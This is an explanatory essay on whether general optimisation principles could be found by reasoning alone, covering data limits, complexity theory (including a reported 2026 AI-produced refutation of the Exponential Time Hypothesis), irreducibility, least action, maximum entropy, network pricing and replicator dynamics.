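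AlphaFold is a better example. It learned to predict protein shapes from structures that laboratories had already measured, and it did much better than decades of physics-based modelling. Protein folding was also the first problem in the scenario that Kelly criticised. But Jones points out that a huge gain on this one task has not by itself done much to speed up drug design, which involves many other tasks.

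The record also has gaps that reading cannot fill. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 1,800 biomedical papers in which researchers had promised to share their data and code. For 93 per cent of the papers, they never did. Another study they mention found that spreadsheet software had introduced errors, such as turning gene names into dates, in one in five genetics papers. A careful reasoner could correct many such mistakes, but it could not recover a measurement that nobody released. Amodei, who once collected data on proteins, adds that even very large datasets often leave out which cells a protein was in, or what stage those cells had reached.

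### Needing fewer experiments

Where new experiments are unavoidable, a better reasoner might need fewer of them. Ten yes-or-no experiments can pick out one theory from 1,024, but only if each splits the remaining theories in half. Testing the theories one at a time takes about 512 experiments on average. Finding an experiment that splits them evenly takes reasoning, because someone has to work out what each theory predicts and find a case where half predict one result and half predict the other. Real theories seldom divide so evenly, and the most informative experiment may be too expensive to run.

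This weakens the bottleneck arithmetic, which assumed a fixed amount of experimental work. If better choices cut the 40 days of experiments to 10, the ceiling rises from 2.5 to 10. A researcher who uses each result to choose the next experiment would still have to run them in order, so ten month-long experiments would take ten months. A mind with no laboratory could use this skill only to pick out the most informative existing results.

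Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that AI will come to need as few examples as a person does to learn, or fewer, though it would still need some data from the real world. The essay also distinguishes extracting data that people already hold from constructing new data. AI can construct data by setting itself problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, which suits mathematics and software well. This does not help with the speed of a chemical reaction that nobody has measured, because checking the answer requires running the experiment.

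### When a simulation can teach something new

Simulation can also produce data without a laboratory. Kelly grants that a simulated cell could run much faster than a real one, but says that researchers would have to test it against real cells, which grow at their usual pace. The need for such testing is a serious problem for a new model of a cell, but less of one for simulations based on equations that are already well tested, such as the laws of motion.

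A simulation can produce a result that is new to everyone, as AlphaGo Zero's style of play was, even though the result already followed from the rules. But running it more times can't supply a fact that is missing from its equations and inputs.

A simulation of the two processes that share 6 units of a resource, using the formulas 12x − x² for A's output and 8y − y² for B's, will always give A 4 units and B 2, for a total output of 44. But suppose that waste from A lowers B's output by x times y, and nobody has noticed. The same division then produces only 36, and the best one is 5 and 1, which produces 37. Running the simulation a million times would not reveal the mistake, but a single measurement of the real processes would give 36 instead of 44 and show that the formulas were missing something.

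If the modellers suspected some harm but did not know its strength, they could run the simulation with a range of values. At a tenth of full strength, the harm moves the best division only slightly, to about 4.05 and 1.95, so a rough guess would do. At full strength, it moves the division by a whole unit, so someone would have to measure the harm.

In all these cases, the rule is to divide the resource so that a little more of it would raise the total equally, whichever process received it. With the harm at full strength and the units divided 5 and 1, a little more for either process raises the total at a rate of 1 per unit, including the damage to B. But to apply the rule to a real pair of processes, a mind would need to know how strongly one harms the other.

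## The case that general optimisation principles run into mathematical limits

A mind that knew exactly how strongly one process harms another would still have to find the best setting for both. With two processes and six units of a resource, that takes a few lines of algebra. But suppose a factory has 100 machines, some pairs of which interfere with each other, and the manager wants to run as many as possible without running any interfering pair. Each machine is on or off, so there are 2^100 possible plans, or about 10³⁰. Even if the manager knows exactly which pairs interfere, a computer checking a billion plans a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

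Supporters of the limits view think that most optimisation problems are like the factory. They expect any method general enough to cover all of them to be too slow or too weak to help, and any method that does help to depend on features that few problems share. Theorems provide some of their evidence, but much of the rest depends on conjectures. In October 2026, two AI companies said that their models had disproved one of the most widely used of these conjectures.

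### No search method is best on every problem

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known theorem of this kind in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). They took a finite set of options and considered every possible way of assigning values to them, giving each assignment equal weight. A search method looks up the value of one option at a time, never repeating an option, and may use the values it has seen to choose the next. Averaged over all the assignments, every method finds good values equally quickly, including one that picks options at random.

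The smallest case has two boxes, each holding a value of 0 or 1, which gives four possible assignments. A searcher can open the left or right box first.

| Values (left, right) | Value seen first, opening left | Value seen first, opening right | Looks to reach the best value, left first | Looks to reach the best value, right first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
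| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Whatever the first box holds, the other box holds a 1 in exactly half of the remaining cases, so opening the first box gives no information about the other. The same is true with more boxes and more values. Among all the assignments that fit what the searcher has seen so far, each unopened box takes every value equally often, so no choice of the next box is better than another.

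The usual reply is that real problems are not spread evenly across all possible assignments. If the third case in the table, with 1 on the left and 0 on the right, never occurs, then opening the right box first becomes the better method, because it finds a 1 in two of the three remaining cases, while opening the left box first finds a 1 in only one.

Nearly all the assignments in the theorem have no pattern. With 20 on-off switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and 2^1,048,576 ways to assign each setting a value of 0 or 1. Fewer than one in 2^48,576 of these can be described in under a million bits. Most problems that scientists study are in this tiny share, because a few equations describe them.

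In the six-unit example, giving process A from 0 to 6 whole units produces totals of 12, 26, 36, 42, 44, 42 and 36. Someone who knows that both processes have diminishing returns can stop after seeing 42, 44 and 42 in a row, because the totals must keep falling on both sides. If the seven totals were arbitrary, they would have to check every one. Shadow prices work in many fields because diminishing returns are common across them.

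Wolpert and Macready concluded that a good method has to build in knowledge of its problem. Their theorem therefore rules out a principle that assumes nothing about the problem. A cross-domain principle needs only some structure that real problems share, and the theorem does not show how much they share.

### A universal method that nobody can use

In one sense, researchers have had a universal method since 1973, when Leonid Levin described one in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*. It works for any problem whose answers a computer can check. The computer runs every possible program at once, giving each a share of the running time that halves with each extra bit of the program's length. It checks each answer the programs produce and stops at the first correct one.

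If the best program for a problem is L bits long and takes t steps, Levin's search takes about 2^L × t steps. The factor of 2^L stays the same however large the problem becomes, so no other method's running time grows more slowly with problem size. But that factor is 1,024 for a 10-bit program and roughly 10³⁰¹ for a 1,000-bit program, which is about as long as 125 typed characters.

Marcus Hutter reduced the slowdown factor to 5 in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002). His algorithm spends part of its time searching all possible proofs for ones that show that some program solves the problem within a stated time. Meanwhile, it runs the fastest program it has so far proved correct. The algorithm also needs extra time that does not depend on the size of the problem but grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If the shortest proof for a useful program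 takes 1,000 bits, the search may need roughly 2^1,000 steps.

Both methods are completely general, but neither has ever given anyone a better solution to a practical problem, so they fail the second test for a cross-domain principle. Their guarantees also leave out the skill of finding a short program without trying the alternatives, which a programmer uses to write a good sorting routine in an afternoon. A more intelligent mind would presumably have more of that skill.

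### How hard the best answer may be to find

On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun, a Danish computer scientist, found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. Anyone could check the length by adding up the distances. But researchers needed another fourteen months, and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer, to prove that no shorter trip exists, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*

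A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if a computer can always solve it in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is in the class NP if every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check that quickly. For example, "Can 60 of these 100 machines run together?" is in NP, because a list of 60 machines that can run together is such a proof. Nobody knows whether P and NP are the same, though most specialists expect that they differ. If they were the same, every problem whose yes answers can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly.

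The factory problem, which mathematicians call independent set, and the round-trip problem are both NP-complete. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for everything in NP, including many optimisation problems from biology, engineering and economics. A proof that P equals NP would therefore come close to the universal principle that, on the limits view, does not exist. Even then, the principle might be useless in practice. If P equals NP, Levin's search already finds such answers in a time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, but with its enormous penalty.

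All NP-complete problems are equivalent by this standard, but the time needed to solve them exactly varies widely, as Impagliazzo and Paturi (2013) point out in *Exact Complexity and Satisfiability*. In 1999 they had proposed a more precise limit, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule lists a position for up to three switches, and it is met if at least one of them is in its listed position. For example, a rule might be met if switch 4 is off or switch 7 is on. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every rule.

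Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (Kovacs-Deak, 2021) lists faster methods, including one by Timon Hertli that makes random choices and takes about 1.308^n steps. For 100 switches, this reduces 10³⁰ steps to around 5 × 10¹¹, but the time still doubles with every two or three extra switches. The hypothesis is that such improvements have a limit, some number c greater than 1 such that no method can solve every 3-SAT puzzle in fewer than c^n steps.

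Hundreds of papers build on this hypothesis. A typical one shows how to translate any 3-SAT puzzle into some other problem, such as the factory problem, without making it much larger. A much faster method for the factory problem would then give a much faster method for 3-SAT, so if the hypothesis is true, neither exists.

### The claim that the hypothesis is false

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the hypothesis. Its manuscript, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes an algorithm that counts all the settings that obey the rules, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any. According to the manuscript, the number of steps is at most 2 raised to a constant times

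n × log log n / √(log n).

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows. The algorithm's running time would therefore fall below c^n on large enough puzzles for every c above 1, including 1.308 and 1.01. The hypothesis rules out such an algorithm.

Anthropic published a separate paper with the same conclusion a few hours later. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), a Turkish news report, the company says an internal research version of its Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input.

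*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with a puzzle that has three switches and two rules, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight possible settings obey both rules. If the rules had no switch in common, one could count the settings that obey each rule and multiply the counts, but they share switch 2.

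The algorithm overcomes this by adding a dial, T, and replacing switch 2 in the second rule with a blend of (1 − T) times switch 2 and T times switch 3. The puzzle is unchanged when T = 0, but when T = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, and the puzzle splits into a part with three good settings and a part with one, for a total of 3 × 1 = 3. In general the total is 5 − 2T. Because this is a straight line, its height and slope at T = 1 are enough to calculate the answer at T = 0, which is 5.

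Larger puzzles give curves instead of straight lines, so the algorithm needs the slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on at each of several dial positions. Most of the difficulty is in limiting the computation needed to find these values. OpenAI's fastest version uses a different method that combines small tables of numbers along a network.

#### How large a puzzle would have to be

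The manuscript gives no value for the constant, and the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. The table shows the multiplier of n in the exponent for constants of 1 and 3. For comparison, the multiplier is 1 for trying every setting and about 0.39 for Hertli's method.

| Number of switches | Constant of 1 | Constant of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| 10⁸⁰ | 0.38 | 1.15 |
| 10^1,000 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
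| 10^10,000 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Even with a constant of 1, the general formula would not match a method that people already had until a puzzle had about 10⁸⁰ switches, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The true constant appears to be far larger. Dias and Lima traced it through the proof of the faster version, for puzzles with at most a few rules per switch. They found that the proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits, compared with 266 for the number of atoms in the universe.

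Anthropic's algorithm has the same problem, though less severely. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated that on puzzles with as many rules as switches, it would overtake the best existing methods at about 2^33,858 rules. He lowered this to about 2^420, or 10¹²⁶, by improving several steps. He also argued that better constants would never be enough. In his model of the running time, no algorithm built on the same grid-like plan can gain on general 3-SAT puzzles with fewer than about 2^6,000 switches. Both companies say in their papers that nobody should expect to run the algorithms.

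#### Who has checked it

OpenAI says that its model found the proof on 16 October and that Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepted it the next day. According to the Czech site Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the manuscript, but that bound is still enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis. Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology expects the proof to survive. According to Tamindir, he adds that people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the claim in the manuscript.

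Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising an independent examination with Ryan Williams of MIT. The three asked OpenAI for all its raw data and wrote that nobody should treat their participation as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and to pay for a conference. Eurasia Review's account suggests that the examination was still going on in late November.

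By then, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted a third proof, in an 18-page paper that they describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that they used ChatGPT extensively but that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, treat the hypothesis as false, while *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) still refers to the new algorithms as "reported". The refutation is probably correct, given that two companies have produced computer-checkable proofs and the third proof is short enough for specialists to read.

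#### What follows if it holds, and if it fails

If the refutation holds, it is a striking success for the reasoning view, because it required no new observation and anyone who reasoned well enough from known mathematics could have reached it. It also shows that experts can mistake their own lack of ideas for a limit of mathematics, though not all of them did. Williams said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he had doubted the hypothesis in public and felt vindicated.

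*Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the usual translations would also carry the improvement over to independent set (the factory problem) and several other problems. The paper gives no such translation for problems in which the chosen parts must form one connected network, because describing that requirement takes too many extra switches. Like Levin's search, the result would be general but not useful, because none of these gains would produce a better plan for a factory of any possible size.

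The new algorithms would weaken the case for mathematical limits less than the headlines suggested. Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told WIRED that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. But Brunner and colleagues show that many of the old results still hold if researchers replace the hypothesis with a weaker one from 1990. The weaker hypothesis is compatible with the new algorithms, but rules out any method that takes only 2^(n^c) steps, where c is a fixed number below 1, such as 0.99. In case that hypothesis also fails, they provide a series of still weaker assumptions that ends at P = NP.

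Whether the refutation holds makes no practical difference to managing a factory. If it fails, the hypothesis becomes an unproved conjecture again, and the limits view gains no theorem. The reasoning view would lose one of its best recent examples, and people would have to ask how three proofs, some of them checked by computer, could all be wrong.

Better reasoning can prove that limits exist as well as remove them. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Scott Aaronson, a leading complexity theorist, now feels for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. Such a proof would confirm the most important conjecture behind the view that general optimisation principles run into mathematical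 limits.

### Systems that may have no shortcut

Complexity theory deals with finding the best option when each one is quick to evaluate. Sometimes evaluating even a single option is slow. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to go through its steps or do an equal amount of work. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) he argues that such processes are common in nature and will prevent AI from ever solving science completely.

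Wolfram's standard examples are rows of black and white cells that change by a fixed rule. Under one rule, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Starting from a single black cell, the pattern after 1,024 steps is two black cells, each 1,024 places from the start, and a short proof shows this without running the steps. Under rule 30, a cell turns black if exactly one of two things was true: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. This rule is hardly more complicated, but the starting cell's sequence of colours looks random, and Wolfram believes there is no shortcut for predicting it.

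Such a belief is hard to prove, and the fate of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a reason for caution. Wolfram also accepts that every irreducible system contains endless "pockets" of reducibility, meaning features that someone can predict quickly. In long runs of rule 30, for instance, about half the cells in the central column are black, and anyone who needs only that proportion does not have to work out the colour of the millionth cell. On Wolfram's account, science is largely the discovery of such pockets, and nobody can list them all in advance. A better reasoner would therefore have plenty to find, though each pocket may apply to only one system.

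Chaos sets a different limit. As with the orbiting body whose error grew tenfold every year, a longer forecast requires a more precise measurement rather than more computation. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that this limits some predictions however intelligent the predictor is. Pinball is one of his examples. If each bounce multiplies an error tenfold, an initial error the width of an atom grows to a centimetre in eight bounces. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum size for the initial error, so even an ideal measurement would not make the ball's path predictable beyond a certain number of bounces.

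Optimising a system does not always require predicting it in detail. A casino cannot predict where the next roulette ball will land, but it can predict very accurately what it will earn from a million spins. That calculation needs only the known odds, so a mind with no new evidence could do it. A good pinball player keeps the ball in play by watching it and reacting, without knowing where it will be twenty bounces later. A mind with no new evidence could work out a good strategy for the flippers, but it could not use that strategy without constantly watching the ball.

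In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that a scientist could start from those laws and work out what the world contains. One of his examples is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top. The nitrogen passes back and forth through the base about 30 billion times a second, so on average the molecule is as symmetrical as the equations that describe it. Heavier molecules turn inside out more slowly. A sugar molecule from a living thing, with around 40 atoms, stays left-handed or right-handed, although the equations treat both forms alike.

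Chemists need the idea of handedness, which nobody would find by inspecting the equations for a few particles. Anderson thought that each level of organisation, from particles to molecules to cells to societies, similarly needs new concepts and laws. If he is right, a biologist cannot use a principle about how atoms minimise energy to work out what a cell maximises, or whether it maximises anything.

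His own work is also a counterexample to the strongest reading of this. The idea that a large system can settle into a state less symmetrical than the laws governing it applies to crystals, magnets and superconductors, and physicists later used it to explain why some elementary particles have mass. One concept can therefore apply at several levels, even if new levels may also need new concepts. Physicists mostly arrived at this one by thinking about materials that others had already observed, which suggests that finding new concepts depends partly on better reasoning.

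### What worst-case limits leave open

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen responds to such arguments by pointing out that results such as those about NP-complete problems concern exact answers to the hardest cases, usually as problems grow without limit. A mind with a practical aim can settle for an approximate answer, accept a small chance of error, use special features of the case, or change the problem to an easier one. The same limits apply to human brains, yet some people are much better at solving problems than others.

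The Swedish tour shows that an approximate answer may be almost as good as an exact one. By June 2003, long before the proof was complete, the researchers had shown that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units. The route they had by March was therefore at most 69 units too long, or less than a hundredth of one per cent. The fourteen months of work on the proof did not shorten the route.

A simple method guarantees that the factory manager switches off at most twice as many machines as necessary. She picks any interfering pair in which both machines are still on, switches both off, and repeats until no such pair is left. The guarantee holds because the pairs she picks have no machine in common, and any acceptable plan must switch off at least one machine from each. If the best plan leaves 5 machines idle, hers leaves at most 10 idle and runs at least 90 of the 100.

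But if the best plan leaves 50 idle, the guarantee is useless, because she might switch off all 100. Mathematicians have proved that some limits on approximation are as strict as the limits on exact answers. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee to run a fixed fraction, however small, of the largest possible number of machines in every factory. In 3-SAT, if each rule mentions three different switches, setting the switches at random satisfies seven-eighths of the rules on average. Johan Håstad proved around the turn of the century that no fast method can guarantee a noticeably larger share, again unless P equals NP.

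These results, however, concern the worst cases. Engineers routinely use 3-SAT programs on puzzles with hundreds of thousands of switches from checking computer chips and software, and the programs often finish in minutes. The puzzles are far from random, because people designed the chips in parts that mostly affect their neighbours.

Gwern's reply shows that a better reasoner could do much better on many problems without violating any theorem, but it is less clear that this helps the search for cross-domain principles. If each gain comes from a peculiarity of one problem, a brilliant reasoner would find thousands of separate tricks and no general law. The reply addresses the claim that complexity makes superior intelligence useless, which is stronger than the limits view needs.

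But some useful features occur in more than one problem. Suppose the 100 machines stand in two halls of 50, and none interferes with a machine in the other hall. The manager can then plan each hall separately, which takes 2 × 2^50 trials instead of 2^100, or more than 500 trillion times fewer. If the machines stand in a line and each interferes only with the next, the problem becomes trivial. She works along the line and, at each machine, writes down the most machines she could have running so far if this one is on, and the most if it is off. She can calculate each pair of numbers from the pair before it, so she needs only 200 numbers to solve the problem.

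The same procedure works for any chain in which each part affects only the next, whether the parts are machines, magnetic atoms or the letters of a gene. It fails for the tangled networks that make random 3-SAT puzzles so hard. Dias and Lima explain that however these networks are divided into groups, a large share of the rules link one group to another. Researchers would have to measure enough of the connections in cells, economies and ecosystems to find out whether each is more like a chain or a tangled network.

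## Optimisation principles that physics, biology and mathematics already share

The procedure for chains is one of several pieces of mathematics that physicists, biologists and computer scientists share. A mind with a library but no laboratory could have found the connections that people noticed by comparing published equations, but it might not have found any that required a new measurement.

### Least action

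Suppose someone throws a ball straight up and catches it two seconds later. Physicists assign a number called the action to every path the ball might have taken in between. They calculate it by subtracting the ball's potential energy from its kinetic energy at each instant and adding up the differences over the two seconds. Hamilton's principle, better known as the principle of least action, is that the action is stationary along the real path. This means that a tiny change to the path makes almost no difference to the action, just as a small step from the bottom of a valley barely changes a walker's height.

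Suppose the ball has a mass of 1 kilogram and gravity is 10 metres per second squared. Consider the paths on which the height after t seconds is a × t × (2 − t) metres, where a is the peak height in metres. All of them start and end in the thrower's hand. The action is (4/3)(a² − 10a), which is −32 for a peak of 4 metres, −33.3 for 5 metres and −32 for 6. The stationary point is at 5 metres. On that path the ball leaves the hand at 10 metres per second and loses 10 metres per second of upward speed every second, as Newton's laws require.

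This compares only one family of paths. To cover them all, take any path x(t) and add a small wiggle η(t) that is zero at the start and the finish. The action changes by

−∫(x″ + 10)η dt + ½∫(η′)² dt,

where x″ is the ball's acceleration and η′ is the speed of the wiggle. The first integral vanishes for every possible wiggle only if x″ = −10, so the ball must accelerate downwards at exactly the rate of gravity. The second integral is never negative, so for a thrown ball the action really is least.

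The lecture notes *Gravitation* (2019) prove that the principle is equivalent to Newton's second law for a particle under any conservative (frictionless) forces, and add that the stationary point is "often a minimum". A weight bobbing on a spring is an exception. Svetitsky (2002) calculated that, over one full cycle, adding a single broad arch to the weight's path lowers the action, while adding a ripple of three or more arches raises it. The real path is therefore a saddle point, where the action is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

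Gray and Taylor (2007), in *When action is not least*, show that for motion along a line the action is always a minimum if the path is short enough, usually a saddle point if it is long, and never a maximum. Lagrange wrote that it could be a maximum, and Gray and Taylor admit making the same mistake. They compare the path to a rubber band stretched over a slippery globe from the north pole. A band that ends before the south pole snaps back when pulled aside, but one that continues past the south pole slides round to the shorter route on the other side. Taking "least" literally, as a sign that nature economises, would therefore lead to a wrong description of a spring's motion.

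*Exploring the action landscape with trial world-lines* (2010) notes that the same requirement leads to Newton's second law, Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, and Schrödinger's equation in quantum mechanics. But each case needs its own formula for the quantity being added up, and the principle does not supply that formula. Maupertuis, Euler, Lagrange and Hamilton found the version for mechanics by reworking known laws on paper, so reasoning revealed the common form, but the particular formulas depended on experiments.

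### Entropy and the price of energy

Suppose someone knows only that a die averages 4.5 over many throws, instead of the usual 3.5. Many sets of probabilities give that average. In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* (1957), the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed choosing the set with the greatest entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which measures how evenly the probabilities pᵢ are spread. Any other choice would assume something beyond the known average. For this die, the six faces get probabilities of about 5, 8, 11, 17, 24 and 35 per cent, each roughly 1.45 times the one before.

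Jaynes later tried the method on a real die, which the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf had thrown 20,000 times in the nineteenth century. Wolf's published counts gave an average throw of about 3.6. If the average were the only constraint, each number should have come up slightly more often than the one below it. But 3 and 4 each came up only about 14 per cent of the time, less often than 1. Jaynes, who had never seen the die, inferred that it was slightly too long in the direction joining the 3 and 4 faces. When he added this as a second constraint, his probabilities fitted the counts closely, though confirming the die's shape would have required measuring it.

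When the known average is an energy, the same calculation gives the Boltzmann distribution, in which a state of energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is a constant that converts units. Physicists derived this distribution in the nineteenth century from the mechanics of atoms. Jaynes derived it from a rule about reasoning with incomplete information, nine years after the engineer Claude Shannon introduced the same entropy formula to measure the content of messages. Neither Shannon nor Jaynes needed a new experiment.

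Temperature is closely related to a shadow price. Suppose bodies A and B share 6 units of energy. A has an entropy of 2 ln x when it holds x units, and B has an entropy of ln y when it holds y units, roughly as two gases would if A had twice as many atoms.

| Energy of A and B | Total entropy | Entropy A gains per extra unit (2/x) | Entropy B gains per extra unit (1/y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
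| 4 and 2 | 3.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 and 1 | 3.22 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Left in contact, the two bodies settle at the greatest total entropy, where a little more energy would raise either body's entropy by the same amount. The same condition fixed the best division of six units of a resource between the two processes, and the numbers here give the same division. The common rate, 0.5, is the shadow price of energy, so a tenth of a unit more would raise the total entropy by about 0.05. Physicists define temperature as one divided by this rate, so both bodies end at a temperature of 2. With 3 units each, A would be at 1.5 and B at 3, and heat would flow from B to A because energy adds more entropy in the colder body.

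Jaynes's method is now used in practice well outside physics. *Maximum entropy modeling of species geographic distributions* (Phillips, Anderson and Schapire, 2006) uses it to map where animals probably live from scattered records of sightings. The program that Ma and colleagues built to look for optimisation laws uses the Boltzmann formula for noisy choices, with a score in place of energy and a noise level in place of temperature. In each new setting, however, someone has to decide which averages to hold fixed, as Jaynes did when the first constraint failed to fit the data from Wolf's die.

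### Prices that run a network

Frank Kelly, Aman Maulloo and David Tan applied shadow prices to internet traffic in *Rate control for communication networks* (1998). In a simple example, two links in a row can each carry 6 megabits a second. One user sends data across both, and each link also has one local user. Giving the long-distance user nothing would carry the most data, 12 megabits a second in total, but would leave that user without service. Kelly and his colleagues' method instead maximises the sum of the users' satisfaction, where each user's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their rate. This gives the long-distance user 2 megabits a second and each local user 4.

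Nobody has to calculate this centrally. Each link sets a price that rises with its traffic, and each sender adjusts its rate until the rate times the total price of its route equals a fixed budget, here 1. At the optimum, each link's price is 0.25. A local user sending at rate 4 pays 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the long-distance user, sending at rate 2 over both links, pays 2 × 0.5 = 1. Kelly and his colleagues proved that simple rules like these bring the network to its optimum, at least when senders learn the prices without delay.

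Engineers had already been controlling congestion for a decade by having computers slow down when the network lost their data. They had designed those rules to stop the network from seizing up. Kelly's theory helped others to see lost or delayed data as a crude price, and to ask what the existing rules were maximising. It also led to better designs, including FAST TCP, which Steven Low and his colleagues developed in the early 2000s for high-speed, long-distance links.

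*Layering as Optimization Decomposition* (Chiang, Low and colleagues, 2007) extended the approach to the whole design of a network. Engineers divide a network into layers, with one controlling how fast data is sent, another which route it takes, and another how the radio signal is shared. Chiang and his colleagues wrote one optimisation problem for the entire network and then split it mathematically, so that each layer solves its own part and prices carry the information between layers.

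Suppose a second local user joins the second link in the example. The best rates become 1.5 megabits for the long-distance user, 4.5 for the local user on the first link and 2.25 for each of the two on the second. The prices are now about 0.22 and 0.44. If the links are wireless and share 12 megabits of capacity, the radio layer can compare the prices and find that capacity is worth twice as much on the second link, without any information about the users. It transfers capacity to the second link until the prices are equal, leaving 4.5 megabits on the first link and 7.5 on the second. All three local users then get 3 megabits, and the long-distance user keeps 1.5.

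Economists had understood prices of this kind for decades, but extending them to networks took mathematics and knowledge of how networks work. The result passes all three tests for a cross-domain principle, since it led to better designs in a second field. But when radio signals interfere strongly, the problem can lose its bowl-like shape, and the prices may then lead to a poor answer or never settle.

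### Selection, belief and learning

Suppose a population contains several types of organism. If type i makes up a share xᵢ of the population and each member leaves wᵢ offspring, its share in the next generation is

xᵢ′ = xᵢwᵢ / w̄,

where w̄ is the average number of offspring. Biologists call this the replicator equation. Bayes's rule, which governs how evidence should change beliefs, has the same form. The new probability of a hypothesis is its old probability, times the probability it gave to the evidence, divided by the average of that probability over all the hypotheses.

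Computer scientists have a third version, the multiplicative weights algorithm. A forecaster follows several experts and gives each a weight dᵢ. After each round, the forecaster multiplies each weight by 1 + ηgᵢ, where gᵢ is the expert's gain in that round and η sets the speed of learning, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The table shows the results of all three versions from the same starting shares.

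| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting share, probability or weight | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Selection: offspring per organism | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bayes: chance that this coin lands heads, after one toss that did | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Multiplicative weights: gain, with η = 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| New share, probability or weight | 0.294 | 0.353 | 0.353 |

Only the ratios between the multipliers matter, and in all three cases they are 1 to 2 to 3. Each round triples the odds of C against A, so odds of 0.4 to 1 become about 23,600 to 1 after ten rounds. The logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount each round, which is why *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) treats log-odds as the natural coordinates for studying selection.

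Theorems also carry over between fields when their conditions match. The biologist Ronald Fisher showed that selection raises average fitness at a rate set by the variation in fitness. In the table, average fitness rises from 1.70 to 2.06, an increase equal to the variance of fitness divided by its mean. The same formula gives the rise in the predicted chance that the next toss lands heads, from 51 per cent to about 62. Computer scientists proved that multiplicative weights does almost as well as the best expert, even if an opponent chooses the gains. With ten experts, 10,000 rounds and gains between −1 and 1, a suitable learning speed keeps the forecaster within about 300 of the best expert's total, or about 0.03 a round.

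Researchers took a long time to notice these shared principles. In a set of slides, the computer scientist Papadimitriou (2014) described the algorithm as "discovered again and again" and listed versions from 1958 onwards. IST Austria's *Life as a kind of algorithm* (2014) also reports that researchers had repeatedly discovered it in computer science, statistics and other fields. The match between selection and Bayes's rule appeared in print in 2009, when Harper's *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* and Shalizi's *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* described it independently. Both equations had been available for decades, and showing that they match takes a few lines of algebra. This case is among the best evidence here that simple connections can go unnoticed in the literature.

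#### Genes as players in a game

*Algorithms, games, and evolution* (Chastain, Livnat and colleagues, 2014) extends the match to sexual reproduction, which shuffles genes into new combinations. It shows that when differences in fitness are small, the standard equations of population genetics are the same as those of a repeated game. The players are genes, each gene's strategies are its variants, and every player's payoff is the organism's fitness. The frequencies of each gene's variants change according to multiplicative weights.

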